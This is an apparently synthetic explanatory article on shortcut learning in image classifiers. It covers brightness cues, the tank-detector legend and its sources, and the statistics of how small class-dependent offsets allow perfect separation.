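# Shortcut learning from average brightness and other simple statistics of a dataset

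## What is a shortcut, and why can a test set miss it?

Shortcut learning is a fault in machine learning in which a program learns to sort examples into classes by an incidental property of the data instead of the property its designers intended. Such a program can score perfectly on its routine tests and still be useless for its purpose. The incidental property may be as simple as brightness. If every picture in one class is a little lighter than every picture in another, the program can separate the classes by averaging the pixels, whatever the pictures show.

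A *classifier* is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers collect examples with the right labels attached, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The classifier's *accuracy* is the share of examples on which its answer matches the label. High accuracy on the training examples proves little by itself, since a classifier with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them. Developers therefore set aside part of the collection, usually at random, and measure accuracy on that part after training, which is called the *held-out test*. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a review of 287 research papers, Bell and Wang (2024) call this the canonical way to evaluate a model. They note that it assumes the held-out examples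 come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same process produced both.

### Mugs, bowls and a longer exposure

Suppose someone building a classifier to tell mugs from bowls takes 500 photographs of each on the same grey table. The camera's exposure time is longer in the bowl session, so the bowls come out lighter. A greyscale photograph is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, here running from 0 for black to 255 for white. The average of these numbers is the image's *mean intensity*, or overall brightness, written $m = (x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$ for an image with pixels $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the mugs have means between 90 and 110 and the bowls between 130 and 150, the rule "bowl if the mean is above 120" classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly.

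The shape of the object is the *intended feature*, the property the designers wanted the classifier to use. The brightness rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that scores well on data collected like the training data but fails when an incidental property of that data changes. For example, the classifier will label a mug "bowl" if it is photographed with the long exposure. The mismatch in exposure is a *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between the data collected and the situations the classifier is meant for. In this case, the bias is correlated with the labels. Mean intensity is a *global feature*, a number computed from the whole input that carries no information about arrangement. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a bowl photograph makes the bowl unrecognizable but doesn't change the mean.

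A longer exposure multiplies the light that reaches the sensor, so pale areas gain more than dark ones. A simpler variant of the fault is a *class-dependent offset*, which is a constant or fixed pattern added to every example of one class and to none of the other. A camera would produce one if its zero level were 40 units too high during the second session.

If 200 of the thousand pictures are set aside as a held-out test, the brightness rule scores 100 per cent on them too, because the bowls among them also came from the long-exposure session. A larger held-out set would not help, because it would only measure accuracy on this collection more precisely, and that accuracy really is perfect. A *shifted test* exposes the rule by using data in which the suspected shortcut is absent, reversed or unrelated to the label. If the photographer takes new pictures of both objects at the short exposure,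 the rule labels every picture "mug" and gets half of them right. If the mugs are instead taken at the long exposure and the bowls at the short one, the rule gets every picture wrong.

### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

A held-out test is meant to catch *overfitting*, a different fault from shortcut learning. An overfitted classifier relies on peculiarities of individual training examples, such as a scratch on one mug, that do not recur in new pictures. Its accuracy is therefore high on the training data and lower on the held-out data. More examples usually help, because a scratch on one mug has less influence among ten thousand pictures. But a shortcut is a regularity of the whole collection, so another thousand photographs from the same two sessions would only reinforce it.

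An experiment by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, has both faults. They generated noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a small red square at a random position on a plain background. The label depended only on whether the square was dark or bright, but in 98 per cent of the training images the background's brightness also indicated the label. Because the square is small, the background largely determines the image's mean intensity. The researchers trained a standard image network on 800 of these images and used another 200, with the same bias, as a validation set, which is held out from training and used to choose between versions of a model. They kept the version that did best on it.

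That version scored 100 per cent on the training images and 97.5 per cent on the validation images, but only 51.1 per cent, about chance, on 1,600 test images in which background and label were unrelated. In 16 of the 800 training images, the background pointed to the wrong label. The network got even these right, so it must have memorised them. This overfitting did not help it on new images of the same kind. The validation set held four, and the scores for each group of images imply that the network got all four wrong, along with one ordinary image. Five errors in 200 still look like a good result. Choosing the version with the best validation score could not have helped either, because background brightness alone was enough to score 98 per cent on that set.

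### Which rules survive which test

The most widely used definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped failures from image recognition, language processing and several other fields under one name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. The paper reaches this definition by starting with every rule that turns an image into a label, most of which are worthless, and narrowing the set. Some of these rules fit the training data, fewer also pass the held-out test, and fewer still pass tests on shifted data as well. The intended solution is in this last group. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the held-out test but fail the tests on shifted data.

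| Rule | Training data | Held-out test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted rule | fits | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | fits | passes | fails |
| Intended rule | fits | passes | passes |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when position no longer depended on shape, its accuracy fell to chance. They point out that at least three rules solve the original task: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Counting white pixels is a brightness rule, because in a black-and-white picture the count determines the mean intensity. The network used position. A convolutional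 network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position, but its design would still allow it to count white pixels.

The training data give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states this formally. Let $f^*$ be the intended rule and $r$ a rule that agrees with $f^*$ on every training example but has a shorter description. The observations alone cannot distinguish $r$ from $f^*$, so a learner that looks for the shortest rule consistent with its data may well end up with $r$. For example, the rule "bowl if the mean is above 120" is much shorter than any description of a bowl.

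Not all definitions of a shortcut require it to be simple. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition. Some researchers require only that the rule fail on shifted data, while others require that the cue have no causal link to the label.

A classifier can also rely on a cue without harm. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows this for a classifier with two inputs. The intended feature relates to the label in the same way in every source of data, while the cue's correlation with the label varies between sources. Any positive correlation in training gives the cue some weight. When the intended feature is itself noisy, the cue outweighs it once the cue's average correlation in training exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, which reflects how reliable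 the intended feature is. Even then, accuracy suffers only on test data where the cue's correlation is below $\gamma$. If the correlation there is negative, the classifier does worse than guessing.

A shifted test therefore has to break the cue that the models depend on, and many do not. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines the leading datasets for such tests. On most of them, models that score higher on the ordinary held-out test also score higher on the shifted one. That pattern disappears when the shift breaks a cue the models depend on, so most of these datasets are probably poor at revealing shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can also produce the pattern, because a test that mixes many kinds of example can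 give a respectable overall score while the models fail on some of those kinds. Data collected elsewhere may also contain the same shortcut, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 paper on chest X-rays, warned.

### A horse and some rats

Psychologists found this problem in animals long before anyone trained a classifier. In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission concluded in September 1904 that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered reliably only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. As the taps approached the right number, the questioner's posture and face tensed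 slightly, then relaxed, and Hans stopped.

Testing the horse on new sums would never have revealed this, because a questioner who knew the answer always gave the cue. In machine learning terms, new sums were a held-out test, while Pfungst's blinders made it a shifted test by hiding the cue. Researchers still call a model a "Clever Hans" classifier when it gets the right answers from the wrong evidence.

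Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by seeing subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is thinly documented, because the paper cites no published experiment, only that Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of the authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. Brightness was a similar shortcut in early work on colour vision in rodents, where most of the evidence suggested that the animals told colours apart by their intensity.

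Machine learning has its own examples, including an urban legend about a network for spotting tanks and a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

### A cue is a shortcut only for a purpose

A feature such as brightness or position is a shortcut only relative to a task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task's relevant features as the ones people want a solution to use. A correlation between the label and any other feature is *spurious*, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper's running example is a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. If the aim is to judge by the bird's body, water in the background is a spurious cue, but if the aim is to judge the same pictures by habitat, the water is relevant and the body is the spurious cue.

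The same paper separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, and a perfectly representative set of photographs would show this. But if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that is an accident of how the pictures were collected. The long exposure of the bowls is also an accident of data collection, which makes it easier to condemn, because hardly anyone would want a bowl detector to depend on it.

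The judgement usually takes more argument. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on the statistical meaning of "spurious", a correlation that is not causal. Far more often, the criterion was whether a correlation holds up on new data (126 papers) or is relevant to the task (104). Both criteria depend on someone's decision. Some change in the data will break any rule, so the developer has to decide which changes matter.

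A cue can be useful without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, the peak brightness of the night and the range of the tide vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. For someone who wants to pick out overexposed photographs, mean intensity is almost all that matters, and the difference between a mug and a bowl is a distraction. In Delzer and Bender's experiment, the intended feature was the brightness of the little square, and the shortcut was the brightness of everything around it.

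## Did a neural network ever mistake brightness for tanks?

The best-known example of a brightness shortcut is a story about a neural network trained to detect tanks. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, told it in an interview filmed in January 2011, Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. An American research institution had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish photographs of a forest with camouflaged tanks from photographs of a forest without them. After a little training, it was right every time. A few hours later, the embarrassed researchers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker than the other, and the perceptron "was just measuring the total amount of light in the scene".

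A perceptron could do this. In its simplest form, it multiplies each pixel by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and labels the image "tank" if the sum passes a threshold. If all the weights are equal, the sum depends only on the total light, which is the mean intensity times the number of pixels. But Minsky gave no name, place or date for the event, and nobody who has looked for a record of it has found one.

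### Two versions from the 1990s

Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told a similar story in RISKS Digest (1994), an online forum about the dangers of computer systems. In a discussion of whether a bank could hide lending discrimination inside a neural network, Pereira argued that tests on new data should reveal such a bias, and added the tank story in brackets. A US defence contractor had supposedly trained a network that found even well-hidden tanks, but on new images from the client it did no better than chance. In both the contractor's training set and its test set, the tank images had a "very different average intensity" from the rest, so the contractor's own test had missed the problem. Pereira called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened.

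The most influential version appeared two years earlier, in the 1992 paper *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* by Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus. In their telling, the US Army trained a network on pictures of a wood with and without tanks. The network did well on pictures from the same two sets that had been kept out of training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one.

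The Dreyfuses concluded that the network had learned to recognise shadows, a different cue from Minsky's. Sunshine raises the mean intensity of a picture, sharpens contrast and casts shadows, and a network could use any of these.

They also introduced the story as a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman looked for the story's source and noticed that this word is missing from Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also published in 1992. The book tells the story in nearly the same words, but reports it as fact, describing it as one of the first applications of neural networks. Neither text cites a source.

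### Why it looks like a legend

The fullest investigation of the story is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected versions from the 1990s to 2017. Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book revises one from 1972, but Branwen found that the 1972 edition does not contain the story. A BBC documentary series broadcast a version in November 1991. The only earlier evidence comes from readers' memories. One recalled hearing the story in a master's course in 1990, and another recalled hearing it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the network.

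The versions disagree about nearly everything:

| Detail | What different versions have |
|---|---|
| Date | the early days of the perceptron; the 1980s; the 1991 Gulf War |
| Who did it | the US Army; a defence contractor; NATO researchers |
| The two classes | forest with and without tanks; American and Russian tanks; real tanks and plywood ones |
| The cue | sun or cloud; the angle of the shadows; film development; sharp or fuzzy photographs |
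| How it came to light | within hours; in the client's own tests; at a demonstration for the military; when robot tanks began shooting at everything |

Versions of the story even differ on which pictures contain the tanks. They are the sunny ones in the Dreyfuses' version and the cloudy ones in a popular version by Fraser (1998), in which the Pentagon fits its tanks with cameras in the 1980s.

The network's fault also differs between versions. In the Dreyfuses' version, the network passes a held-out test and fails only on pictures from another day, as a classifier using a shortcut would. In others, it fails on the first pictures outside its training data, which would be a sign of overfitting. If those pictures came from the same two days, the weather can't explain the failure, because a rule based on the weather would still have worked.

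People garble true stories too, so variation alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. The citations are stronger evidence. A distorted account of a real event can usually be traced to an obscure original that says something slightly different, but Branwen could trace the tank story only as far as Dreyfus or another recent source.

Kaufman also doubted the story because some of its earliest tellers already called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, and because it lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts. In addition, many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened. Military secrecy could have kept them quiet, which weakens this last argument. Kaufman had also assumed that the event, if real, happened only five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that assumption in 2017 after a reader pointed him to 1964 research on recognising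 tanks.

The story has continued to spread anyway. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. One of the reports under that entry is Branwen's essay, which argues that the incident probably never happened.

### A question from the audience

The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email of February 2013, which its recipient posted in the LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested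 that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin did not write that anyone had checked this, or that the system had later failed. He was also recalling a remark from fifty years earlier, and he could have heard many other versions of the story since. His email is still better evidence than anything else in the file, because he was describing something he did himself.

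Branwen suggests how this remark could have become the legend. In his account, the speaker could not have answered the question on the spot. People in the audience thought it a good point and repeated it, and over time the possible flaw came to be described as a real one. Tellers then had to explain how somebody discovered the mistake, and they made up different endings. Dreyfus put one version into print, and it became the standard.

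Branwen thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall of Philco, an electronics company owned by Ford, who were developing a tank detector for the US Army in the early 1960s. Some evidence supports this. Kanal and Randall presented the work at an electronics convention in Los Angeles in August 1964, which matches the city and roughly the date that Fredkin remembered. They used 50 images with tanks and 50 without to design the system, and another 50 of each to test it. Fraser's version has the same numbers, with 100 photographs of each kind and half of them locked in a vault for the test.

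The match is not exact, though, because "random net" describes a perceptron, whose first layer was often wired at random, better than it describes the Philco system. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, funded by the US Army, also tried a perceptron-like machine on tanks in aerial photographs, although Branwen argues that early neural network researchers paid little attention to tanks. Fredkin may have been listening to somebody outside the Philco group.

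### Why the Philco detector is a poor fit

Even if the Philco system was the one Fredkin heard about, it is unlikely to have mistaken brightness for tanks. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, describe a two-level classifier that worked on small sections of aerial photographs. The equipment turned each section into a grid of ones and zeros. In the later version the grid was 32 by 32, with 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8. The first level decided whether each block looked like part of a tank, and the second counted the votes. Kanal and Randall calculated the weights from statistics of the sample images, whereas a perceptron adjusts its weights step by step as it makes mistakes.

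On the 100 test images, every picture with a tank got at least 11 of the 24 votes and every picture without one got at most 7, so any cut-off between those numbers would have classified them all correctly. But this was only a held-out test, which a shortcut could also have passed, so Fredkin's question would have been fair.

The answer lies in how Philco prepared the images. Before turning a picture into ones and zeros, the engineers applied a *Laplacian*, a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours and so picks out edges. Along a single row of pixels, it computes the second difference,

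$$D_i = x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}.$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every pixel leaves this unchanged:

$$(x_{i-1}+c) - 2(x_i+c) + (x_{i+1}+c) = D_i + (c - 2c + c) = D_i.$$

For example, pixels of 100, 100 and 140 give a second difference of 40, and so do pixels of 140, 140 and 180. In two dimensions, the usual version adds the four nearest neighbours and subtracts four times the middle pixel, so a constant added to every pixel still cancels. Branwen quotes a 1962 report from the project in which the engineers wrote that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so they were dealing with the problem two years before the Los Angeles convention.

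The filter does not remove every trace of the lighting. If a longer exposure multiplies all the pixels by a factor $k$, it also multiplies the second differences by $k$. This has no effect if the next step only records whether each result is above zero, but with a higher cut-off, a picture with more contrast would produce more ones. Shadows also survive the filter because they have edges, so the Laplacian rules out a constant difference in brightness as the cue, but not the Dreyfuses' shadows. Branwen doubts the shadow explanation for a different reason, which is that the photographs appear to come from similar, possibly controlled, lighting conditions. He is also cautious about the filter because he found the 1964 paper's description of it hard to follow, and he says only that it isn't clear the system could have relied on overall brightness.

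There is also no sign that the detector failed. In a 1991 foreword, Kanal recalled that it worked so well that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. The Army then moved the promised funding to a rival optical method. Kanal was not a neutral witness, and secrecy could also have hidden a failure. But the secrecy would explain why nobody at Philco published anything to contradict the rumour.

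### Bach in the corner of the page

Minsky told another story in the same interview, and this one is more credible because he was involved. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish the scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by students at the local conservatory. When the friend showed him the data, Minsky noticed that one set had a single whole note in one of the bottom corners of the page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. He suggested that the perceptron was using this difference, and the friend checked the data and told him he was right.

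This is still one man's memory of an unpublished experiment. Minsky first said the notes were in the left-hand corner, then said the right, and he didn't name the friend or explain how the friend confirmed the guess. If the corner separates the two sets of scores, the machine could have used it, but to show that it did, the friend would have had to cover the corner and test again. Even so, Minsky saw the scores himself and worked out the cause, whereas he didn't say how he knew the tank story.

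The notes in the corner are also a local pattern in a fixed place, like the position of the stars and moons in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, whereas total light is a global feature. A filter that removed differences in brightness would have left the notes in place.

### Does it matter whether it happened?

Fraser wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrates a real problem so well. The story does work as an illustration, because Delzer and Bender's network relied on background brightness and failed in much the way Pereira described.

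The story cannot establish that a military project failed in this way, or how often such failures occur. It is also a poor guide to how people discover them, because each teller seems to have made that part up. Branwen thinks people should stop telling it, because researchers who build tools for finding shortcuts need real cases to test them on, and because the story makes neural networks sound like toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to spot. Writing about the image networks of 2017, he also thought this failure had become much less likely than in the 1960s. Scientists have published better examples, using real data in which a constant offset distinguished the classes.

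## How can average brightness alone separate two classes perfectly?

In Minsky's story, one set of photographs was only slightly darker than the other. A single pixel would be almost useless for telling the two sets apart, but averaging an image's tens of thousands of pixels cancels most of the random noise and preserves the difference between the classes. Whether this is enough to separate them perfectly depends on how much the images vary in overall brightness for other reasons.

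### Fifty thousand weak clues

In the simplest case, every pixel of a picture in the dim class equals a grey level $a$ plus random noise, and every pixel in the bright class equals $a + \delta$ plus noise. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two classes are equally common, so the best threshold for a picture's mean brightness is halfway between the two grey levels, at $a + \delta/2$.

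The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The sum of $d$ pixels therefore has a variance of $d\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $d$ to get the mean divides the variance by $d^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/d$. The noise in the mean thus has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, while the gap between the classes is still $\delta$. The rule makes a mistake when the noise pushes the mean more than $\delta/2$ in the wrong direction, which happens with probability

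$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{d}}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

Image classifiers often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so $d = 50{,}176$ and $\sqrt{d} = 224$. Suppose that $\sigma = 50$ and $\delta = 2$ on the scale from 0 to 255. A rule that uses one pixel has an error probability of $\Phi(-0.02)$, so it is right about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all the pixels reduces the noise from 50 to 0.22, and the error probability falls to $\Phi(-4.48)$, or about 3.7 mistakes per million pictures.

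The number of pixels matters as much as the size of the shift. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the same shift of 2 gives an accuracy of only 74 per cent. Doubling the shift to 4 in the larger pictures, or doubling their width and height, reduces the error to less than one in a billion billion. The formula never gives an error of exactly zero, but no test set could be large enough to distinguish an error this small from zero.

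*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same argument to show that a classifier can be more accurate using many weak clues than one strong one. In the paper's model, one feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, while each of $d$ others is barely related to it, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other. Averaging the $d$ weak features gives more than 99 per cent accuracy once $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, so a classifier that maximises accuracy will rely on them.

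The averaging rule is fragile. An adversary who moves each weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong class reduces its accuracy to below 1 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on the ordinary data is at most 19 per cent accurate against such an adversary. In the picture example, the adversary would darken each bright picture by 2 grey levels and lighten each dim one by 2. If the difference came from two cameras, swapping the cameras would have the same effect.

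### Would anyone see the difference?

A person looking through the pictures would probably not notice a shift of 2. *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings* gives a formula, based on earlier experiments, for the smallest difference in grey level that people can see against a background. That difference is 3 levels at mid-grey, about 6 on white and about 20 on black.

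Measurements of this ability vary widely, though. *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies* cites one estimate that people can distinguish about 30 shades of grey and another of about 870. In the paper's own test, fourteen experienced observers could not tell 64 tones apart, which would require seeing steps of 4 levels. If the estimate of 870 is right, a shift of 2 levels is visible under ideal conditions. But someone checking a dataset compares photographs of different things, which usually differ in brightness by far more than 2 levels.

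### Variation that all pixels share

Those ordinary differences in brightness are also an obstacle for the classifier. The calculation so far assumed that every picture in a class has the same underlying brightness, and that only independent noise disturbs it. Real photographs vary as a whole, because one shows snow and another a cellar. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of this overall brightness within a class. A random amount that is added to every pixel is also added in full to their mean, so its variance, $\tau^2$, does not get divided by $d$. The error becomes

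$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/d}}\right).$$

With $\tau = 20$, the shift of 2 that gave almost perfect accuracy now gives 52 per cent. More pixels would not help, because $\sigma^2/d$ is already only 0.05, compared with 400 for $\tau^2$. The table shows how quickly the advantage disappears, for pictures of the same size and with the same pixel noise:

| Variation in overall brightness ($\tau$) | Accuracy with a shift of 2 | Shift needed for 99.9% accuracy |
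|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9996% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 84% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 58% | 31 |
| 20 | 52% | 124 |

Correlation between neighbouring pixels is a milder problem than variation shared by the whole picture, which averaging cannot reduce. If the pixels in each block of 16 by 16 always rise and fall together, the picture has only 196 independent parts instead of 50,176. The noise in the mean is then 3.6 instead of 0.22, and accuracy with a shift of 2 is 61 per cent. A picture with more blocks would average away more of the noise and raise the accuracy.

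Neuroscientists have encountered the same limit in the brain. Early recordings showed that a single neuron could often detect a faint stimulus about as well as the whole animal. This was puzzling because an animal that pooled many neurons should do much better. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes one proposed explanation, that the neurons' noise is correlated, which limits how much pooling can help. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* makes the same point about devices that decode movements from brain signals, where averaging over many neurons does not reduce their shared noise.

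An image generator shows both effects in a real network. Developers train a diffusion model by adding more and more noise to pictures and having a network learn to remove it. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined Stable Diffusion, a popular generator of this kind at the time. At the last step of its training, the input was supposed to be almost pure noise, but it still contained the original picture multiplied by 0.068, under noise multiplied by 0.998. Any single value therefore holds little information about the picture. But averaging over a grid of, say, 64 by 64 values shrinks the noise to 0.016, so the picture's mean is still detectable. The network learned to match the brightness of its output to this mean. In use, the generator started from pure noise, whose mean is always close to zero, so it made pictures of medium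 brightness even when asked for solid black.

One remedy, offset noise, adds the same random number to every pixel of a colour channel during training. The mean of the noisy input then no longer indicates the mean of the picture, and according to Lin and colleagues the network learns to ignore it. They considered this a trick that left the underlying flaw in place. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (Kutsuna, 2024) works out the mathematics for a modified version of the method. In the formula above, the variance of the average brightness has one part, $\sigma^2/d$, that shrinks as the number of pixels grows, and another, $\tau^2$, that comes from the shared offset and does not shrink.

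### How much real pictures vary

A value of 20 for $\tau$ is modest for ordinary photographs. *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* (Shir, Abudarham and Mudrik, 2021) reports the brightness of 240 pictures of people handling suitable and unsuitable objects, prepared for psychology experiments. Their mean brightness was about 146, with a standard deviation of 33 to 34 between pictures. With this much variation, 99.9 per cent accuracy would take a shift of more than 200 levels, which is impossible in practice because a picture with a mean of 146 is only 109 levels from pure white.

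Classes of real photographs can differ very little in average brightness. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* (Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner, 2013) compared pictures with and without animals from two collections. The average brightness of the two classes differed by 0.21 standard deviations in one collection and 0.02 in the other. If brightness is roughly normally distributed, a rule based on brightness alone would be about 54 per cent accurate on the first collection and 50.4 per cent on the second.

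Some datasets vary much less. *Transfer Learning in General Lensless Imaging through Scattering Media* (2019) plotted the mean and variance of the grey values in 200 images from each of several standard collections. These values differed widely between images in CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) but were much more alike in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The same offset would therefore be a better cue in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than in CIFAR-10.

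Average brightness can thus separate two classes perfectly if the shift between them is large, or if the recording conditions keep everything else steady. The mugs and bowls met both conditions. The classes were 40 levels apart, and the image means within each class covered a range of only 20. If $\tau$ was about 5, the threshold was four standard deviations from the centre of each class, which gives an error rate of about 3 in 100,000.

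### Offsets where little else varies

An offset need not cover the whole picture. To allow for any fixed pattern, let $\Delta$ be the list of differences between the class averages, one for each pixel. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each pixel varies within a class and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. A linear rule compares a weighted total of the pixels with a threshold, as a simple perceptron does. With weights $w$, the average totals of the two classes differ by $w^\top\Delta$, and the totals within a class have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The ratio between these two numbers is largest when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The error of this best linear rule is

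$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\right).$$

This is a classical result about Fisher's linear discriminant. Cai and Zhang (2018), in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis*, note that no classification rule does better than it when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. *High Dimensional Classification for Spatially Dependent Data with Application to Neuroimaging* (2020) uses the same formula for images in which nearby points are correlated. When the shift and the shared brightness are both uniform, that formula reduces to the one with $\tau$.

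If the pixels vary independently, $\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is the sum of $(\Delta_i/\sigma_i)^2$ over all pixels, where $\Delta_i$ is the class difference at pixel $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is that pixel's standard deviation. A pixel with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 50 contributes 0.0016. A pixel with a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 contributes 0.25, about as much as 156 of the noisier pixels combined.

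A small offset can therefore be enough where the data vary little. Suppose each picture has a blank border one pixel wide, made of 892 pixels whose values vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. An offset of one grey level in the border separates the classes with an error rate below one in a trillion. The offset would be hard to detect in the mean of the whole picture, which it changes by less than 0.02. If the border does not vary at all, as when every picture is padded with pure black, any offset there gives an error of exactly zero. The resting level of a sensor and the noise floor of an instrument also tend to vary little, and constant offsets in such places have produced near-perfect results in real scientific studies. If the border's pixels do not vary independently and the whole border drifts from picture to picture, this drift limits accuracy just as $\tau$ did.

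A classifier can also cancel out shared brightness if the offset covers only part of the picture. If the 2 grey levels in the earlier example with $\tau = 20$ are added only to the top half, subtracting the mean of the bottom half from the mean of the top half removes the shared brightness and leaves the offset, with noise of standard deviation 0.45. The accuracy is 98.7 per cent, compared with 52 per cent when the same offset covers the whole picture. This works less well on real photographs, because the top often shows sky and the bottom ground, and their brightness varies separately. Even so, a large variation in overall brightness does not make a dataset safe from small offsets.

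The formula gives the error when $\Delta$ and $\Sigma$ are known, but a classifier has to learn its weights from examples. Cai and Zhang note that the standard estimate of Fisher's rule fails completely when there are many more pixels than examples, because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Much simpler methods may still find the offset, such as averaging the training pictures of each class and assigning a new picture to whichever average it resembles more. In the first example, with a shift of 2 and no shared variation, this method reaches about 99.2 per cent accuracy with 500 training pictures per class, without being designed to use brightness.

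All these percentages assume a normal distribution. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, warns that real datasets often contain outliers and more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The mean of 50,000 independent pixels is still very close to normal, but overall brightness need not be. A few badly overexposed pictures could cause more errors than the formula predicts.

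### What zero errors can establish

A test set is finite, so a score of 100 per cent does not prove that a classifier never makes mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$, it gets $n$ independent examples right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, for instance, has a 13 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 200 pictures. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of $p$ for which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

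$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in this approximation, known as the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the exact version for small trials of new treatments, where doctors may be tempted to call a drug harmless because none of a few patients had a bad reaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the approximation to medical papers from 1975 and describes its current use in drug regulation.

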